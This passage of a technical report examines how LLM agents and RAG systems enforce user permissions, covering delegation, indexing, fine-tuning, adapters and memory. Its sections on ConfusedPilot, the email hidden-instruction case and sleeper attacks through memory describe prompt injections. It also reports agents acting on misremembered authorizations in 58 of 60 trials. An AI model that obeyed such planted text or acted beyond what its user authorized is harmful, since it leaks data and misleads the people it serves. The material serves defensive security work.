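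ScopeGate doesn't apply the user limit, though. It compares each call with the operator's rules, and its published procedure never looks up the user's permissions. If the rules allow refunds of up to $500, ScopeGate allows a refund within that limit whether the request came from Dana, who may issue refunds, or from Sam, who may not. It therefore enforces the agent's ceiling, C(a), in fine detail but leaves out the user's permissions, P(u).

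An operator could add the missing part by using the login session to choose each user's approved values. But Mellafe Zuvic requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation, so that nothing the agent reads can alter it. If Dana lost a right halfway through, the agent could still use it until the conversation ended, unless the database checked her rights again.

### When one agent hands work to another

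In the refund example from the proposal to OWASP, a support agent passes the job to a privileged finance agent. A token that names the user would let the finance agent detect that this user can't approve refunds. It wouldn't limit what the finance agent could do for a user who is allowed to approve refunds.

Dantuluri and Sundi call for the same narrowing as DelegateGuard, with each agent's permissions fitting inside those of the agent before it. If u is the user and S₁ to Sₙ are the permissions of successive agents, then

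Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ P(u)

Suppose Dana asks the support agent to refund the order in ticket 412, up to $80. The support agent gets permission to read that ticket and refund that order. It passes only the refund permission to the finance agent. An attacker who takes over the finance agent can't read any tickets through it, even though Dana can read all of them. If Sam starts the same chain, P(u) contains no refunds, so no agent further along can have permission to issue one.

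Dantuluri and Sundi found little support for this in current software. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. None of the three frameworks limited delegated authority by default, and none is presented as an authorization system. MCP does better because each of its tokens works at only one server, but it doesn't narrow permissions from one agent to the next or record how authority passed between them.

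They also built a broker, a program that stands between the agents and their tools. When an agent delegates part of its job, the broker issues the next agent a new, short-lived token with permissions that can't exceed the first agent's. The token works only for the agent that receives it. The broker itself checks each tool call. If somebody revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it, which ordinary token exchange doesn't guarantee.

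In 2,000 randomly generated cases, a compromised sub-agent could carry out an average of 1.5 actions through the broker. When the agents instead shared one broad credential, the sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. Dantuluri and Sundi determined the size of this difference when they chose how large to make the environment and how small to make the tasks. The test does confirm that the code enforces the narrower permissions, and that adding more tools to the environment doesn't give the sub-agent more power.

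The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which adds almost no delay. But the tests used no live model, and the broker has only about 160 lines of code and is unreleased, so nobody else can examine it. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They also report one attack that succeeds by design, in which an attacker impersonates the agent a token belongs to and uses that token. The system therefore depends on identifying each agent reliably.

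The token exchange standard allows this narrowing but doesn't require it. A token can record a chain of agents by nesting one *act* field inside another, so the payment system could see that the request passed through the support agent before it reached the finance agent. But under the standard, earlier agents are listed for information only, and the payment system must base its decision on the user, the current agent and the token's other main fields. Any narrowing therefore has to happen when the authorization server issues the token, and a server could instead give the last agent in a chain all the permissions that the first one had.

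## When data from several users is mixed

A ticket database that receives Dana's identity can look up which tickets Dana may read. But an agent often answers from a copy of the data made earlier, such as a search index, a saved memory or the model's weights. A copy can combine text from many people and may not keep the permissions of the originals.

### An index of everyone's files

Many workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions about a company's documents. Software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software converts it into a vector too, finds the passages with the nearest vectors (often five or fewer), and adds those passages to the model's prompt.

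The simplest arrangement is one index for the whole company. The search compares meanings, regardless of who is asking. The index also needs as much protection as the files, because an attacker can reconstruct most of a passage's text from its vector, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The system can apply the user's permissions after the search or before it. If it filters afterwards, it finds the nearest passages in the whole index and discards those the user may not read. This works badly for someone with few rights. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, express the problem as an inflation factor:

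λ = passages in the index ÷ passages in the index that the user may read

To return k permitted passages, the search has to examine about λ · k passages. For the clerk who may read 200 of 2 million files, λ is 10,000 if each file is one passage, so finding five permitted passages means examining about 50,000. If the search stops earlier, the clerk's answer leaves out files the clerk may read. Han and colleagues note that in a hospital, a missing record could change a treatment decision.

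If the system filters passages by permission before searching, it searches only those the user may read. It could keep a separate index for each role, but it would then store every shared passage several times. Han and colleagues instead group passages into blocks, each containing passages that exactly the same roles may read, then copy some blocks and merge others within a storage limit. In tests on three datasets, their method searched 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier system that builds indexes for the most useful filters. For users who may read most of the collection, searching one shared index and filtering the results afterwards is still more efficient.

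The two methods also differ in how much can go wrong. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, cites a test in which fetching passages first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. But a late filter can still keep such text from reaching the model. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) examined the exact text that a model would receive from a store of saved memories. Without a permission check, 82% of 100,000 such texts contained something forbidden. Checking permissions either before or after the search reduced this to zero, and both methods found the same number of relevant permitted items. The late filter's task was easy in this test, because it examined 20 items and only eight were distractors, whereas the clerk's search would have to get past thousands.

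A late filter also works only if its developer wrote it correctly. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated typical bugs in filters that developers add to their own applications, and two queries in 1,000 leaked data. None leaked data when the database applied the access rule to every row. The leak rate depends on the choice of bugs, but the result supports OWASP's advice to let the system that holds the data decide who can access it.

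Either way, the check has to come before the model reads the text. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an email in which Bob asks Alice to suggest a day for a meeting. A hidden instruction tells Alice's assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. The assistant finds $7 million and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. A filter that scans the draft for financial figures finds only a date, and Alice will probably send the reply. Bhatt and colleagues would keep the revenue out of the prompt unless Bob is also allowed to read it or Alice consents. This extends the rule for shared chat channels to email recipients.

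### A file withdrawn an hour ago

Suppose Omar, the engineer, has been helping prepare the sale of a subsidiary. The company's index copies the text and permissions of every file at noon and 6 p.m. At 2 p.m. Omar leaves the project, and an administrator removes Omar's access to the sale plan. At 3 p.m. Omar asks the agent what is happening with the subsidiary.

| Permissions checked | Filter before the search | Filter after the search |
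|---|---|---|
| Copied at noon | Omar gets the plan | Omar gets the plan |
| Current at 3 p.m. | Plan withheld | Plan withheld |

Only the age of the permission list matters here. Looking up the current permissions of every file before each search could be slow, so a sensible design would use the noon list to narrow the search and then check the few results against the current list. The second check can only remove files, so if Lena gained access to the plan at 2 p.m., Lena's searches would miss it until 6 p.m. That delay is inconvenient but doesn't leak any data.

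Checking current permissions doesn't help if the text has changed. Suppose the administrator leaves Omar's access alone at 2 p.m. but deletes the sale price from the plan. At 3 p.m. Omar may still read the plan, so the check succeeds and the index returns the noon version, which includes the price. To prevent this, the system has to update the index along with the file. *Beyond Similarity Search* did so by keeping documents and vectors in one database and changing both in a single transaction. When it kept them in separate systems, the vectors lagged by an average of 3.54 milliseconds. That lag is negligible, but the system started updating the vectors immediately instead of waiting until 6 p.m.

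Operators have a reason to delay removing one role's vectors from a large shared index. Many indexes link each vector to its neighbours, and a search follows these links. Han and colleagues point out that removing the vectors can break so many links that the operator has to rebuild the index. If the index is divided into blocks by role, the operator can make the change in one place.

### ConfusedPilot, 2024

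In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of delay in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They deleted a document from SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, and kept asking Copilot the same question. Copilot went on using the document for about 164 seconds. When they removed the information from the document instead of deleting the whole document, the information remained in Copilot's answers for about 183 seconds.

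They attribute the delay to periodic indexing, while people change files and permissions in real time. The experiments measured deletion, so the delay after an administrator withdraws someone's access may be different. Even three minutes can matter. If an owner shares a confidential file by accident and Copilot indexes it before the owner withdraws it, a colleague might still learn what it contained afterwards, even if nobody opened it while it was shared.

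The other attacks in the paper use planted instructions. Eve, a saleswoman in a fictional company, shares a false sales report containing the sentence "This document trumps all other documents". When the sales director, Bob, asks Copilot about sales, it reports Eve's version and leaves out the genuine report. Another sentence in the false report makes Copilot omit the link to its source. If Eve also labels the report confidential, Copilot refuses to discuss the subject, so Bob can't get the genuine figures from Copilot.

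RoyChowdhury and colleagues call all of this a confused deputy problem. Under Siu and colleagues' definitions, however, Eve's attack is an indirect prompt injection, because Bob is allowed to read both reports. The case of the deleted document is closer to that of Hardy's compiler, because Copilot could still use text that its user could no longer open.

The timings are for Copilot in 2024 and may no longer hold. Researchers have since developed better ways to apply permissions inside databases and indexes. However, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that checking a user's identity before the search doesn't neutralise planted instructions. Copilot was still following such instructions in the ReLeak attacks of 2026.

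### Why a trained model can't filter by user

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of text, such as the company's own contracts. Training on each document slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the same weights carry the effects of every document. When Lena asks such a model a question, it doesn't fetch a passage, so code has no passage permissions to compare with hers.

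Filtering the answer doesn't solve this. Bhatt and colleagues point out that software can recognise a card number but can't determine whether a paraphrased remark about pay policy came from a file Lena can't open. They also reject differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, because it still allows some leakage. A company's secret may also appear throughout a department's files, and protecting that many related records together would make the model perform too poorly to be useful.

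Their solution is to control access to the model as a whole. Let D be the set of documents used for fine-tuning and R(u) the set of documents that user u may read. User u may use the model only if

D ⊆ R(u)

The more documents the company uses, the fewer people are allowed to use the result. Priya, Omar and Lena are all allowed to read the handbook and the budget, but only Priya is allowed to read the salaries and only Omar is allowed to read the server logs.

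| Files used for training | Who may use the model | Pairs of user and file |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook, budget | Priya, Omar, Lena | 6 |
| Handbook, budget, salaries | Priya | 3 |
| Handbook, budget, server logs | Omar | 3 |
| All four | Nobody | 0 |

Bhatt and colleagues look for the combination with the most pairs. Finding it can take impractically long in a large company, so they use a shortcut. They treat the users on each distinct permission list as a possible group, collect every file open to the whole group, and add anyone else who may read all those files. Microsoft offers an initial version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data.

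Bhatt and colleagues leave the problem of permissions that change later to future work. If Lena loses access to the budget, the company has to take the shared model away from her or train another on data that excludes the budget.

### Models divided by permission

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, try to let one model serve people with different access rights. They group training records that require the same credentials into domains. For each domain they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original model unchanged. When a user sends a question, the login system determines which domains that user may access, and the model loads only the matching adapters. Data from the other domains can't influence the answer, because the weights trained on it are not in use.

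Many users have access to more than one domain, so Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways of combining them. They divided public sets of questions into domains, such as art and geography, and measured how much accuracy changed when the model used the adapters for the wrong domains. A larger gap means that the right adapters contributed more knowledge of their own. These are the average gaps for Llama-3.1-8B when a user had access to two domains:

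| Design | How it combines domains | Gap on SimpleQA (general facts) | Gap on GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Runs both adapters and averages their effects | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Merge | Combines the trained adapters into one | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Union | Trains a new adapter on both domains' data | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Union worked best by a wide margin, but it needs a separate adapter for every combination of domains that any user can access. With ten domains there could be 1,023 combinations, although Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer. Adapters also make some permission changes easy. If Omar loses access to a whole domain, the system stops loading adapters trained on that domain when he sends a prompt. But if one file moves to a more restricted domain, the company has to retrain every adapter that was trained on it.

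A second test checked whether an auditor could tell from the model's responses which domain's data the active adapter had learned. A score of 1 means the auditor could always tell, and a score of 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. With one active domain, most scores were close to 1, which Jayaraman and colleagues take as evidence that the separation works.

In a follow-up, *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) interpret the same score differently. They tried to reduce the interference between merged adapters by preserving the direction in which each one changes the model, but this worked no better than ordinary averaging. Their merged adapters scored about 0.61 in the audit, and they take any score above chance as a sign that the design can't guarantee privacy. Both interpretations have some basis. A model that reveals what it learned does no harm if the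 user is entitled to that data, but it would harm the company if the company loaded the adapter for someone else. Neither test measured how much secret text an unauthorized user could extract. The merged models also scored at most about 0.012 out of 1 on SimpleQA, so they are a poor guide to how useful a divided model could be.

Other results are more encouraging. Lazier et al. (2025), in *AC-LoRA*, use a similarity score to merge the responses of several adapters, and report strong isolation and performance at least as good as other leading ways to mix adapters. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge is not cleanly separable from a model's general abilities. It proposes steering the model's internal activity according to the user's permissions, with no extra training. But the restricted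 knowledge then stays in weights that process every user's questions, so the protection depends on the steering working each time.

### One user's notes in another user's session

An agent's memory raises the same question as an index, but here software writes the text and has to record whose it is. *Entity-Collision* (2026) documents a bug in a memory system that kept each user's messages private. In its example, Alice writes that she is meeting Mallory at 3 p.m. at the Whitebridge. A background program uses a model to extract this fact and saves it as a new memory without recording an owner. The system treats memories without an owner as its own and makes them available to everyone, so other users can see what Alice wrote in a private message. The developers found the bug before it affected any outside users, and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the message to the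 fact.

Identifying the requester correctly doesn't help if the code doesn't then check that requester's permissions. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service that divided a customer's agents into groups called fleets. An agent without permission to read another fleet's memories could still fetch one by its ID number. The service had identified the agent, but the code that handled requests by ID number checked only that the memory belonged to the same customer. The developers fixed this on May 31, 2026, and after that 36 repeated attempts all failed.

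Simple measures can stop leaks between users once the cause is found. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traced leaks between simulated users to a search over all users' memories at once. Giving each user a separate store blocked the leaks, as did filtering by owner or checking who owned the results.

Saved answers need permission checks too. Suppose Priya asks why the project is over budget and the agent's answer mentions salaries. If the system stores that answer to save time and gives it to Omar when he asks the same question, it doesn't search any files or call any tools, so it skips the usual permission checks. The system should reuse an answer only for someone who is allowed to read all the information used to produce it.

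Some developers want agents to share what they learn. ShareMem, described in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), separates experience that could help any user from each person's preferences. The paper calls for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing, because the benefit depends on separating the two correctly.

Memory can also carry an attacker's instructions. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) defines a "sleeper attack" as one in which an agent saves planted text during one interaction and acts on it during a later, unrelated request. Leading agents remained vulnerable even when they resisted most attacks that had to work immediately. The text could persist in the conversation, in memory or in a reusable skill, and skills were the most vulnerable. If Sam's and Dana's agents share a memory, text planted in Sam's session could take effect with Dana's permissions. ClawMMU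 gives each memory the lowest authority among its sources, which would prevent this, provided the system records those sources correctly.

Correctly recording who said something may not be enough to prevent unauthorized actions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studied agents that remember what people have authorized. A filter kept a memory only if every message it cited was visible and came from someone with the right to give authorization. This removed most of the false authorizations. In tests of 30 cases where a false one had survived, the agents took the unauthorized action in 58 of 60 trials, but they never did so with accurate memories. The surviving memories named the right person but misstated what that person had authorized or whether it still applied. For example, Dana might approve one refund on Monday, and the agent might remember on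 Tuesday that Dana approves refunds in general. A check outside the model should therefore look up Dana's approval in the system that recorded it, not in the agent's memory.

### Files that too many people may open

Suppose somebody has saved the payroll spreadsheet in a folder that all staff can open. Lena has never looked there and wouldn't know what to look for, so the file has been protected mainly by the effort it takes to find it. Then she asks the agent what designers at the company usually earn. The search finds the spreadsheet because its contents match the question, and every check succeeds because the spreadsheet is in P(Lena), even though nobody meant to give her that permission.

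There is some evidence that companies let too many people open sensitive files. Bhatt and colleagues cite a news report from November 2024 that Microsoft's customers had discovered Copilot could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. Copilot can read only what its user may read, so the most likely explanation is that the permissions on those files were too broad. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call mistakes in access control very common in companies with thousands of employees, but they don't measure how common. Neither source shows how many files are exposed in a typical company.

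The task limit would help here. An agent preparing a design brief for Lena could search only the project's folder, so it couldn't read the payroll spreadsheet even if the file's permissions were wrong. But when Lena asks a general question about the company, nobody can say in advance which folders the agent will need.

The company can also correct the permission, but the correction may not reach every copy of the data. A search that checks current permissions will exclude the spreadsheet at once, and one that relies on copied permissions will exclude it after the next refresh. A fact the agent has already saved to the memory it keeps for Lena stays there until somebody deletes it. If the company fine-tuned a model while the spreadsheet was open to everyone, the salaries may have influenced the model's weights, and the company would have to withdraw the model from everyone who isn't allowed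 to see the salaries.
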